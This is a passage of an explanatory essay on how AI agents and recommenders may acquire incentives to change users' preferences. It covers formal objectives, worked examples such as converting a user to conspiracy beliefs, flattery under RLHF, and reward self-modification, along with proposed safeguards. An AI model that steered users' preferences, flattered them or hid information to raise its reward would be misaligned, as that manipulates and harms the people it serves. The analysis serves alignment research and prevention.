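The case for scoring each day by that day's preferences, rather than the whole month by a single day's, is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. If Alice eats a burger on Friday, Friday's Alice is the one who enjoys it or feels ill, so it seems odd to give the meal a lower score because Monday's Alice disapproved.

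### What foresight is good for

Foresight removes several failures of the initial-reward and re-planning objectives. Erin's assistant now picks the flexible meal plan, because its day-by-day value is 90 and the other plan's is 10. Derek's assistant leaves him alone, because his misery as a poet would lower the plan's score. The man with the water keeps his modest target, because his anxiety would count too.

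An assistant can prepare only for changes it can predict, and current assistants often miss changes that have already happened. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on months of simulated conversation in which life events changed what a user wanted. Every model chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Better memory didn't restore the lost accuracy, because the user had mentioned the event but never stated the new preference.

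A better forecast would help Erin, but it would also show the assistant how to change her tastes. Suppose she scores a bowl of instant noodles −5 on the first day, but it leaves her with a lasting craving, so she scores every later bowl 12. Ten days of noodles then total 103, while the spicy and mild dinners she would otherwise have wanted total 100. To prepare for a change in her taste, the assistant has to predict her taste under each plan, and it can use the same predictions to find the plan that would give her tastes that score well. The formula treats a change the assistant causes the same way as one that was coming anyway.

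*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in agents that can rewrite their own goals. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives it full marks whatever it does. A "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future step by the goal it will hold then, makes the replacement and then has no reason to play well. The paper shows that an agent avoids this if it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current goal. However, an agent that judged its plans by a person's current preferences in the same way would have a reason to keep those preferences from changing.

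### When influence pays

With natural Bob's −100 for the first showing and influenced Bob's 100 for each later one, showing conspiracy content for H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

while doing nothing earns 10H. At two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the agent leaves him alone. At three steps they are 100 and 30, and influence wins at every longer horizon. Diana's trainer faces the same numbers, so it nudges her from three steps on.

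Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for finite, deterministic models with two preference states, old and new. The person starts with the old preferences, switches to the new ones only if the agent takes a particular action, and can never switch back. If life after the switch scores better on average than the best life without it, an agent with a long enough horizon will cause the switch.

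To put this in symbols, let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and preference state θ. Let s′ be the world state just after the switch. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) > max r̄(π₀, s_0, θ_old),

where the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never cause the switch, then the real-time-reward objective creates an influence incentive once H is large enough.

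Let B be the left side of the inequality and A the right side. Reaching and making the switch takes a fixed number of steps, so it can reduce total reward by only a fixed amount, while the gain from switching keeps growing. In a finite deterministic model, any long trajectory consists of loops plus a bounded remainder. Over H steps, an agent that switches can therefore earn at least B·H − c, and one that never switches can earn at most A·H + d, for some constants c and d. Switching therefore earns more whenever H exceeds (c + d)/(B − A).

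Bob's case doesn't quite fit the theorem because his belief wears off if the agent does nothing, but making the belief permanent would leave the totals above unchanged. Influence gains an average of 90 per step and loses a fixed 200, so it scores higher once H exceeds 200/90, or about 2.2. If natural Bob scored the first showing −100,000 instead of −100, influence would still score higher from 1,113 steps on. However strongly he objects, a finite score can only raise the value of H above which the agent overrides him.

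Giving less weight to later steps can prevent this. If each step counts for at most 0.55 times as much as the one before, the agent leaves natural Bob alone at any horizon. The same discount would stop Diana's trainer and make an assistant worse at preparing for distant changes.

### Longer horizons can add or remove incentives

Some researchers have recommended short horizons to guard against influence, while others have found that longer ones can help. Carroll and colleagues show how both can be right. If only ten steps count, training can't reward a plan that takes twenty steps to change someone, so a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. It also leaves more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the reward given up to achieve it, as happens with Bob. But some influence increases reward at first and does damage later. A longer horizon counts that damage, which is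 why YouTube explored longer horizons as a remedy for clickbait.

A similar argument applies to chatbots. *Position* (2026) calls for language models optimized for people's well-being. It objects that training on judgements of single sessions favors replies that feel supportive at the time, even when the user does worse over the following weeks. Scoring the model over those weeks would let a developer count that harm. But if each week's score came from the user's preferences in that week, the model could also raise its score by changing what the user regards as doing well.

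The same influence can pass through several of these stages as the horizon grows. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent chooses at the start either to do nothing throughout or to influence the person throughout. The person gives a score of 1 to each step of doing nothing and −10 to each of the first two steps of influence. Their preferences then change, and they give the third step of influence 9, the fourth 8, and each later step one point less than the last. This might describe a craze that has to be pushed on people at first and later wears off.

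| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Too short to change the person |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Influence possible but unprofitable |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Influence still unprofitable |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence best |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence still best |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Influence unprofitable from here on |

A developer who tested this system at horizons of five and twenty would find no influence incentive and might wrongly assume there was none at ten.

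The option with the higher score may keep changing as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence earns 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone earns a fraction of a point at first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence has the higher total at every odd horizon and the lower total at every even one. The theorem doesn't apply, because both options average 1 per step in the long run. Carroll and colleagues consider such alternation very unlikely in practice.

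In more realistic settings, a product can influence its users in many ways, and each way increases reward at a different planning horizon. A longer horizon might stop a recommender from misleading people into clicking, but also let it learn how to make them addicted.

### Retraining a short-sighted system

A recommender that chooses one item at a time can still have long-term influence if it predicts a long-term metric and its developers keep retraining it, both of which were true of YouTube's 2016 recommender. Bob's case shows how the influence can arise.

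Suppose a session with Bob lasts three steps, and the predictor estimates the session's total score for each possible choice. The first version of the system leaves natural Bob alone and shows conspiracy content only to people who already believe it. Occasionally it chooses at random, so the developers have data on both options. When it leaves Bob alone, the session totals 30. When it randomly shows him the content at the first step, he scores that step −100. But he is now a believer, so the system shows him more and he scores the next two steps 100 each, which brings the session's total to 100.

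After retraining, the predictor gives 100 for showing Bob the content and 30 for leaving him alone, so the next version shows it to him immediately. A system that planned all three steps in advance would have done the same.

This is policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Let Q^π(s, θ, a) be the expected total from taking action a now and following the current policy π afterward. Developers estimate Q^π from logged sessions, and the next policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each situation. If the estimates are right, this can't lower the expected total, because the old policy's choice was always one of the options. In a finite model, the expected total stops changing between rounds only when the policy is the best possible one. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest treating the longest horizon in a system's metrics as its effective horizon.

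Engineers use this mechanism deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes how to build a far-sighted recommender from a short-sighted one by reusing its logging, training and serving components to predict long-term engagement. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one round of policy improvement to raise long-run engagement. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) proposes deriving each policy by improving the previous one, which suits recommenders because companies update them frequently. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) optimizes whole sequences directly. We can't tell from higher engagement whether a system changed what people wanted or just served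 it better.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a learning system behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing how the system is trained can reveal it. In Bob's case, the first version showed no sign of an incentive to convert him. One round of retraining revealed it, although nobody had changed the metric or how the system chose.

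### A plan that every self rejects

Bob's two selves disagree, so any objective must conflict with the preferences of one of them. Carroll and colleagues also give a case in which the two selves agree, but the real-time-reward objective favors a plan that goes against both. In this case, influencing the person changes their preferences for the next step, and doing nothing restores their original preferences.

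| Who scores the step | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer that the agent always do nothing, so there is no normative ambiguity. But over ten steps, the best plan under the real-time-reward objective is to influence the person nine times and do nothing at the last step. This plan scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, compared with 50 for always doing nothing. The original self would score this plan 5 and always doing nothing 50, while the changed self would score them 205 and 250.

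The agent gains because the changed self scores everything 20 points higher. With an ordinary reward function and a fixed number of steps, adding 20 to every score doesn't change which policy is best, but here it determines the outcome. If we subtract 20 from each of the changed self's scores, that self still ranks plans the same way, but doing nothing now scores highest under the objective.

Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the objective and to respect the person's judgement when all their selves agree. A defender of the objective could reply with the example of a daily pill that lifts someone out of depression. The person dislikes taking it whether they are low or well, but everything goes better when they are well. In a DR-MDP, both selves would score "no pill" higher, because a reward function can't directly rate the preference state. A real patient would probably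 count the better mood and take the pill. The disagreement is over whether the extra 20 points reflect a better life or just more generous scoring, which can't be determined from the table.

A related problem arises for agents that learn which reward function to maximize. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker, which is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1 by the doctor's. Asking the mother subtracts 1 point by either function. The child still asks her, because that scores 9 instead of 1, although both functions rate asking her as the worse action. This child uses the reward function learned at the end, but the result again depends on comparing scores from different scales. Armstrong and colleagues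 prove that whenever an agent can steer what it learns in this way, its reward functions can be relabelled so that its best policy is worse than some other policy by all of them.

### Adding up the scores of different selves

The real-time-reward objective counts a point of reward from one self as equal to a point from another. One alternative is to put every self's utility on a common scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person making decisions over time as several selves with conflicting interests, and normalizes each self's utility by the best and worst options available.

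If we normalize each of Bob's steps in the same way, the action his current self prefers scores 1 and the other scores 0. Doing nothing then earns natural Bob H points over H steps, while showing him the content earns H − 1, so the agent leaves him alone at every horizon. The agent also does what both selves want in the case they both reject. But an agent that starts with influenced Bob keeps him influenced, and Diana's trainer never nudges her while she is tired. Normalizing also discards how much is at stake, so a self in agony counts no more than one making a trivial choice.

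Refusing to compare selves at all also has a drawback. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) recounts a result from the theory of choice over time: if plans must stay consistent as time passes, then under certain mild axioms the preferences of the first period alone determine the plan. The usual way to avoid this is to treat each period as a separate generation and combine the generations' preferences, which again assumes that their utilities are comparable.

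A defender can also accept Bob's numbers as accurate. If natural Bob loses 100 once and influenced Bob gains 100 at every later step, then converting him is right, and our discomfort only shows that we dislike conspiracy theories. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a starker version of this choice, in which a pill would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raise their lifetime satisfaction. This defender has to say that taking the pill would be better for that person, even if they refuse it, while the post argues that it could be worse for them.

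Carroll and colleagues reply that the defence requires both that the different selves be comparable and that the method used to learn their reward functions be accurate enough to make the comparison meaningful. Natural Bob's score of −100 is his answer to a question about conspiracy content, and he may not have meant it to measure how bad it would be to become someone else.

This suggests that he should have given a lower number. If he truly objects to being converted, his score for the first showing should fall as the horizon grows, so that influencing him never scores higher than doing nothing. Over ten steps, −801 would be enough, since showing the content throughout would then total 99 and doing nothing would total 100. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this is strategic voting, in which each self picks numbers to get its way. Influenced Bob can do the same, and he only has to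 raise his 100 to 101 to give conversion the higher total again. Natural Bob would then lower his score further, and the two would keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

Even if the scores are honest and comparable, we still have to decide whether to add them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines someone injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. You didn't want to become an addict and you always regret it, but those wishes are weaker than the daily craving. Adding up satisfied desires implies that the injection made your life better, which Parfit finds implausible. He makes a similar objection using a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth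 living. If we add up the value of each day, the second life scores higher once it is long enough.

His remedy is to count only global preferences, meaning those about a whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. The addict has a clear global preference, because both before and after the injection they would rather not be addicted. Bob's global preferences don't settle his case, because his two selves hold opposing views about how the agent should treat him throughout.

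## Scoring the plan by later or end-of-episode preferences

One way to settle the disagreement between Bob's two selves is to let whichever self exists at the end decide. This is the final-reward objective, which favors the policy with the highest expected value of

R_θH(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_θH(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_θH(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

The formula is the initial-reward one with θ_H in place of θ_0. The person is already in θ_0 when the agent starts planning, but the agent's plan helps determine θ_H.

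The case for this objective is that people learn. Someone who has lived with a decision for a year usually knows more about it than when they made it, and has had time to work out what they care about. Carroll and colleagues describe this as the intuition behind the objective, but warn that it doesn't account for the agent's influence.

### How the agent picks its own judge

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the agent plans for a single step.

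| Plan for one step | Real-time-reward total | Final-reward total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

If the agent shows him the content, Bob is a believer by the end of the step and approves of what happened. Under the real-time-reward objective, the agent converts him only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a designer could protect him with a short horizon. The agent converts him under the final-reward objective however short its horizon is.

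Natural Bob's objection to conspiracy content doesn't affect the best policy, even if his −100 becomes −1,000,000, because he is no longer natural by the time he scores being shown it. Only the 10 he gives to doing nothing matters, so he could protect himself by exaggerating how much he likes being left alone, but not by exaggerating how much he hates conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this objective constrains influence even less than the real-time one, because earlier selves' preferences don't count.

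Derek's assistant can exploit the same feature with better timing. Its best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step, when he stops and his old ambition returns. Ambitious Derek then looks back with approval on his years as a poet. Suppose he gives 10 to each step he spent as a poet and 0 to any other step. If he was a poet for nineteen of twenty steps, the plan scores 190, even though he gave those nineteen steps a total of −190 at the time.

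In the kitchen game, the robot has a reason to block the plates until a player who likes delivering them gives up and carries onions instead. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who prefers onions can get 3 extra points from a soup, while one who prefers plates gets 1. The real-time-reward objective gives the robot the same reason, since under both objectives it scores higher by changing the player's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

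Carroll and colleagues also see a resemblance between end-of-episode scoring and standard RLHF, in which a person usually reads each reply to the end before judging it. If we treat every word or word fragment as a step, the reader's state of mind after the last step determines the score for the whole reply. A model can therefore score well by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues admit that the comparison stretches the idea of a preference change, since it assumes that readers return to the same starting state before each reply. The resemblance is closer if a user rates a whole conversation after it ends.

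### Where the final judgement helps

The final-reward objective handles clickbait better than the real-time-reward objective. In the earlier example, ten pieces of news total 80. Replacing any one of them with clickbait leaves the user disillusioned at the end, and the final-reward objective scores the whole sequence by the disillusioned user's preferences. That user scores news 4 and clickbait 1, so the total is only 37. The real-time-reward objective still allows clickbait at the last step, because nine pieces of news at 8 each and a final piece of clickbait at 10 total 82.

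Scoring by later preferences also allows help that a person resists at first but is later grateful for, as many people have been when someone got them to exercise. When energized, Diana gives the nudge a reward of 100, so her trainer nudges her at any horizon, even if she starts out tired.

Carroll and colleagues consider whether energized Diana is her "higher self", but point out that Diana may have good reason not to want to be bothered. They label converting Bob undesirable, leaving Diana alone more or less acceptable, and nudging her hard to assess. The final-reward objective has to score the two cases the same way because their reward numbers are the same.

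### Later information and later preferences

When people change their minds about a past decision, it is either because they have learned how it turned out or because their standards have changed. The argument that people learn is a good reason to trust their later information, but a much weaker one for trusting their later preferences.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a simple case of later information. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he gets box A, he will wish he had chosen B, and if he gets B, he will be satisfied. He ranks the boxes the same way after either outcome, because he wants the diamond in both cases. A helper who gives him box B serves a preference he already had.

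AI agents can learn from outcomes in this way too. *ReLiveGym* (2026) evaluates agents over weeks of replayed real events. In one method it examines, the agent gets a daily record of what it committed to and how events turned out, including how many false alarms it raised. The outcome shows whether an alarm was false without changing what counts as a false alarm. Experiments in which people see simulated outcomes before giving a rating rely on the same idea.

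In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) imagines deciding whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. Joining would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and lead her to value those traits. She can predict that she will be glad she joined, but she argues that this is not a good reason to join.

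When she is deciding whether to stay in and work on a paper or see a movie, tomorrow's gladness about having worked is a good guide. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, explains that on Harman's view the gladness is evidence that she should do the work, while the reason to do it is something else, such as a deadline. That reason already exists tonight. In the army case, the gladness may be evidence only of what the army does to recruits.

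Harman states the contrast as two principles, one for beliefs and one for preferences. Under the first, if you reasonably expect to hold a belief reasonably in the future, and to be no worse informed then, you should hold it now. Some philosophers accept this because it amounts to treating your future self as an expert. Harman rejects the parallel principle for preferences, which adds the condition that you expect to be no worse placed to evaluate things. According to Howard, Harman thinks people can reasonably prefer a trait that has shaped them even if having it is worse for them.

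Another difficulty is that people may be glad of whichever choice they make. Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. She can predict that if she has the child, she will love it and be glad of her choice, and that if she waits, she will be glad she waited. If later gladness were enough to show what she should do, she should both have the child now and wait, which is impossible.

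Howard applies this to decisions on someone else's behalf, which is closer to an AI agent's position. In a supposedly true story, an old circus clown said on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically, and that he blessed his father for it. Howard argues that the father couldn't justify this by predicting his son's gratitude. He would have to consider what his son would think in all the relevant possible futures, including those in which nobody broke his legs.

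The final-reward objective compares all these futures, since it scores every policy, but this doesn't solve the problem. Each future self scores his own past, and the agent picks the policy with the highest score. If the clown gave his childhood a score of 100, and the uninjured man he could have become gave his own childhood 90, the objective would favor breaking the boy's legs.

### When the agent decides what the person learns

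Scoring a plan by what a person prefers after learning more is safer only if the person gets the information fairly. Suppose Alice's assistant shows her ten accurate studies suggesting that an occasional burger does little harm, and leaves out ten that suggest otherwise. A year later she approves of everything it ordered and feels better informed than when she started. Harman excludes cases in which a person is later glad because of misleading evidence, but Alice has no easy way to tell that hers is one of them.

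Giving people all the facts doesn't fully separate the two kinds of change either, because people also respond to how the facts are worded. Kanwal and Tran recount a classic finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. An assistant has to choose some wording, and that choice may affect how the person later scores its behaviour.

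*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reports that the form of help can also affect later judgement. Its 221 participants received AI advice, advice with a statement of confidence, or feedback, and then judged cases without help. On cases that depended on a hidden criterion, the feedback group was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 48.0% for advice and 46.2% for advice with confidence. On cases with known criteria, the feedback group did worst, at 74.2%, compared with 78.3% for advice and 80.1% for advice with confidence. No group did best on both kinds of case, so even "what this person would think after learning more" depends on how they learn it.

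An agent can also mistake a preference it created for information about what the person wanted all along. The forum post *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* describes an AI that can force heroin on someone or leave them alone. If it forces the drug on them, they desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, they make a moderate effort to avoid heroin. If the AI treats this later behaviour as evidence of what the person wanted, forcing the drug on them produces strong evidence that they wanted it.

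A designer can also learn how people view a change afterward, without changing anyone, by asking those who have already been through it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the value of the experience. She discusses the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they are glad their children exist. A designer who asked former users whether an assistant had changed them for the better would face a similar objection.

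### Idealized later selves

A designer could instead score the plan by the preferences of a hypothetical later self. The agent can't shape that self because nobody will ever become it. In the DR-MDP framework, this is a privileged-reward objective, which scores every step by a single reward function, R_θ*, that the designer considers correct. The agent's actions don't affect θ*, so it can't raise its score by making the person's preferences easier to satisfy.

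Philosophers have proposed several candidates for θ*. Informed-preference theories use what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Ideal-observer theories require more than this knowledge. Carroll and colleagues cite Richard Brandt, whose observer is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, and Roderick Firth, whose observer knows and perceives everything.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had the character they aspire to, and had matured further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

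In the diamond example, Fred is missing only one fact, but another of Yudkowsky's examples involves a change in his character. Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that person would be horrified by the murder. Yudkowsky gives that person's preference authority because the present Fred wants to be more like him. Fred's own aspirations therefore determine which later preference counts, and the AI can take it into account without first changing him.

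Longer extrapolations are harder to explain to the person whose wishes are being extrapolated. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should go only as far as a friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. For the AI, he suggests giving distant selves more power to forbid than to command. If our distant selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying it. He writes, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Later in the essay he becomes less sure that the AI's starting procedure should include these rules about influence.

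One objection is that nobody can reach these ideal states, so a designer can't ask the ideal self anything or check a prediction of its answers.

There may also be more than one ideal self. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and says he would need years of education before he could write the code for a good one. Different possible Freds would probably write different AIs. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that this kind of idealization produces too many ideal selves to guide a real person. Yudkowsky says, in a remark quoted on the forum page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that where extrapolation could end in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them itself.

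Choosing the ideal conditions is itself a value judgement. Requiring calm, for example, gives less authority to what people think when they are angry, and someone who believes that anger can reveal injustice will object. A designer could ask the ideal self which conditions are right, but would first have to decide which ideal self to ask. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers choose the starting point, even if the procedure can later rewrite itself, and that different starting points may lead to different results. *On the limits of idealized values* raises concerns about idealization, including circularity and indeterminacy, and questions whether idealized values can serve as a privileged, authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions.

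Even a well-chosen θ* doesn't rule out influence. If the designer uses ambitious Derek's reward function as θ*, the assistant pushes him into poetry, as it does under the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues don't object to a privileged reward function that leads to good behaviour, but they think one would be hard to find for complex settings.

### When is the end?

A designer who uses a real person's final judgement still has to choose when to ask for it. Suppose Diana's trainer has ten chances to nudge her during the day. If she scores the day while still energized from the last nudge, nudging her every time totals 1,000, so the trainer does that. If she instead scores it at midnight, she is tired whatever the trainer has done. Nudging her every time then totals −1,000 and leaving her alone totals 100, so the trainer never nudges her.

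Neither time is obviously the right one. If the time is fixed and the agent knows it, the agent can also prepare the person for it, as Derek's assistant does by letting him stop writing just before he looks back.

Early judgements are easier to collect, but they can favour the wrong behaviour. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), on assistants that offer help unasked, distinguishes immediate reactions, task outcomes, and changes in trust and burden across many sessions. It warns that rewarding an assistant whenever people accept its help favours offers made when acceptance is easy, and may overlook people who would have benefited. If the assistant stays silent, it can't observe whether someone needed help, even if it waits longer for a reaction.

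People who judge a plan later have seen more of its consequences, but their judgements can have biases of their own. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people who have already invested in a failing course of action are more likely to persist with it, even when stopping would be best. Someone who has followed an assistant's advice for a year may therefore defend it partly because of the time and effort they have put in.

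The person's standards change over a lifetime too. In the research Kanwal and Tran describe, adolescents care more about novelty and social approval, while older people prioritize emotional stability and meaningful relationships. At eighty, someone knows how the friendships they made at twenty turned out, which is later information. They may also care less about the excitement of those years, which is a later preference. Waiting longer brings more of both, but by then the agent can no longer change how it treated the twenty-year-old.

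## Objectives that limit the agent's influence on preferences

Choosing whether a person's initial, current or future preferences count doesn't limit how much the agent may shape the person. Several proposals add such a limit, mostly by comparing the person with who they would have been if the agent had not acted.

### Scoring by the preferences the person would have had

The natural-shifts objective accepts that people change, but counts only the changes that would have happened without the agent. Carroll and other researchers used the idea in a 2022 study of recommender systems. As Carroll and colleagues write it for DR-MDPs, it favors the policy with the highest expected value of

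Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Every self the person might have become by step t on the baseline scores that step, and each score counts in proportion to that self's probability. The agent can't change these probabilities, so it can't raise its score by turning the person into an easier judge.

This works well for Erin. Her taste would turn mild anyway, so her assistant chooses the flexible meal plan. It doesn't feed her instant noodles, because every bowl still scores −5, as she would rate it without the craving.

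This objective also helps Bob if he starts out influenced. On the baseline he is influenced at the first step and natural from then on, so the agent shows him conspiracy content once and then stops. But if the agent replans at every step and restarts the baseline from Bob's current state, influenced Bob scores the first step of every new plan, so the agent keeps showing him the content and he never recovers.

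The objective can also override what a person wants now. Suppose that without the agent, Bob would have had a 40% chance of picking up the belief from a friend by a certain day. Showing him the content that day scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and doing nothing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. So the agent shows him the content even if he never met the friend and still wants to be left alone.

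Derek would have stayed ambitious on the baseline, so his assistant still pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues add that an agent with this objective won't help people's preferences improve beyond their natural course. For example, Diana would have stayed tired, so her trainer never nudges her.

### Forbidding any departure from the natural course

Carroll and colleagues also propose constrained real-time reward. The agent maximizes the real-time-reward total, but may use only policies that satisfy

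P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π) = P(θ_0, θ_1, … | π_noop).

In words, every possible sequence of preference states must be exactly as likely as if the agent had done nothing. This rules out influence by definition, including accidental influence. Derek's assistant has to leave him alone, because he can't become a poet without his preferences changing.

The constraint has no effect if the agent couldn't have changed the person's preferences anyway, as with Erin's spicy and mild dinners. Otherwise it rules out a lot, including a tutor getting a student interested in algebra and a recommender introducing someone to a band they come to love. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. The agent also can't prevent harmful changes that would happen without it. If a friend would have converted Bob, the agent may not talk him out of it, even if Bob asked it to beforehand.

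### Requiring every possible self to agree

A less strict rule allows influence if none of the person's possible selves objects. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π by the reward function R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD objective accepts a policy that meets this condition if no other policy that meets it is better by one self's reward function without being worse by another's. They took the condition from game theory, where a deal should leave no participant wishing they had stayed out. They note that it generalizes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was beneficial.

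They illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing, in which case Taylor stays undecided. Suppose Taylor's three possible selves score the outcomes as follows.

| Who scores the outcome | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
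| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

This is a case of normative ambiguity, because the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best. But all three selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so the rule forbids the system to do nothing and lets it recommend either one. Carroll and colleagues let the tie be broken arbitrarily, and suggest that later work could look for a fair way to divide the gains among the selves. Breaking the tie arbitrarily avoids having to compare one self's points with another's, but it would also let a developer who owns a cooking school send everyone in Taylor's position there.

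Such agreement is easily lost, because every self the agent could bring about has a veto. If the system could also persuade Taylor to love being undecided, the undecided Taylor would veto both careers, even if the system never intended to create that self. So the more ways an agent has of changing people, the less the rule may allow it to do. Natural Bob vetoes all conspiracy content and tired Diana vetoes all nudges, which leaves only inaction in both cases. Carroll and colleagues say that perhaps nobody should build a system that has no unambiguously good actions. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations where people want help.

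The rule can also be too permissive. According to Carroll and colleagues' table of best policies, it allows an AI system to make the man with the water anxious, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. All his possible selves would rather he drank two units than one. The anxious self suffers from his anxiety, but his reward function penalizes both plans equally for it, so he has no reason to veto the plan that caused it.

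### Removing the route through the person's preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's reason for influencing people instead of forbidding the influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their main example is a person's preferences. The rest of the world is "robust", and the agent may freely pursue reward through it.

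To score an action a, the designer first simulates what would happen if the agent took a default action ā, and records how the person's preferences develop. The designer then simulates action a, but overwrites the person's preferences at every step with the recorded ones. The score is the total reward in this second simulation, or

U(a) = total reward given a, with Z = Z_ā,

where Z stands for the delicate part of the world and Z_ā for the course it would have taken under the default. No causal path now runs from the action through the preferences to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this score has no instrumental control incentive over the preferences, in the sense of Everitt and colleagues' narrower test.

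They demonstrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed in the simulation, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes in the delicate state even though it has no reason to cause them.

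The natural-shifts objective replaces a person's preferences only where they are used to score the agent's behaviour. The path-specific objective also replaces them where they affect what the person does. This second replacement protects the man with the water, because in the simulation he keeps his target of two units and drinks one whatever the system says, so the system gains nothing by worrying him. It doesn't protect Derek, because the simulated Derek becomes a poet and stays ambitious, which scores well even though the real Derek hates being a poet.

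Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. But they also note that if the content a user finds most interesting happens to radicalize them, a system whose only objective is to interest them will still radicalize them. One example can show that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove and comes in degrees.

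Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender experiment was unstable. They used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earns a point for each click. Users who click return more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics the system shows them. Every ten steps, the training procedure copies the best-scoring systems over the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may try to win loyalty by being good. They then changed the score used to choose which systems to copy, so that it was calculated with users' interests from a baseline.

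Three baselines were tested: interests frozen at the start, interests as they would develop under random recommendations, and a simple rule for how interests grow. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system shows the same topics more often. Removing the incentive therefore removed only part of the influence, and the rest came from recommending accurately.

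### Learning a reward function without steering it

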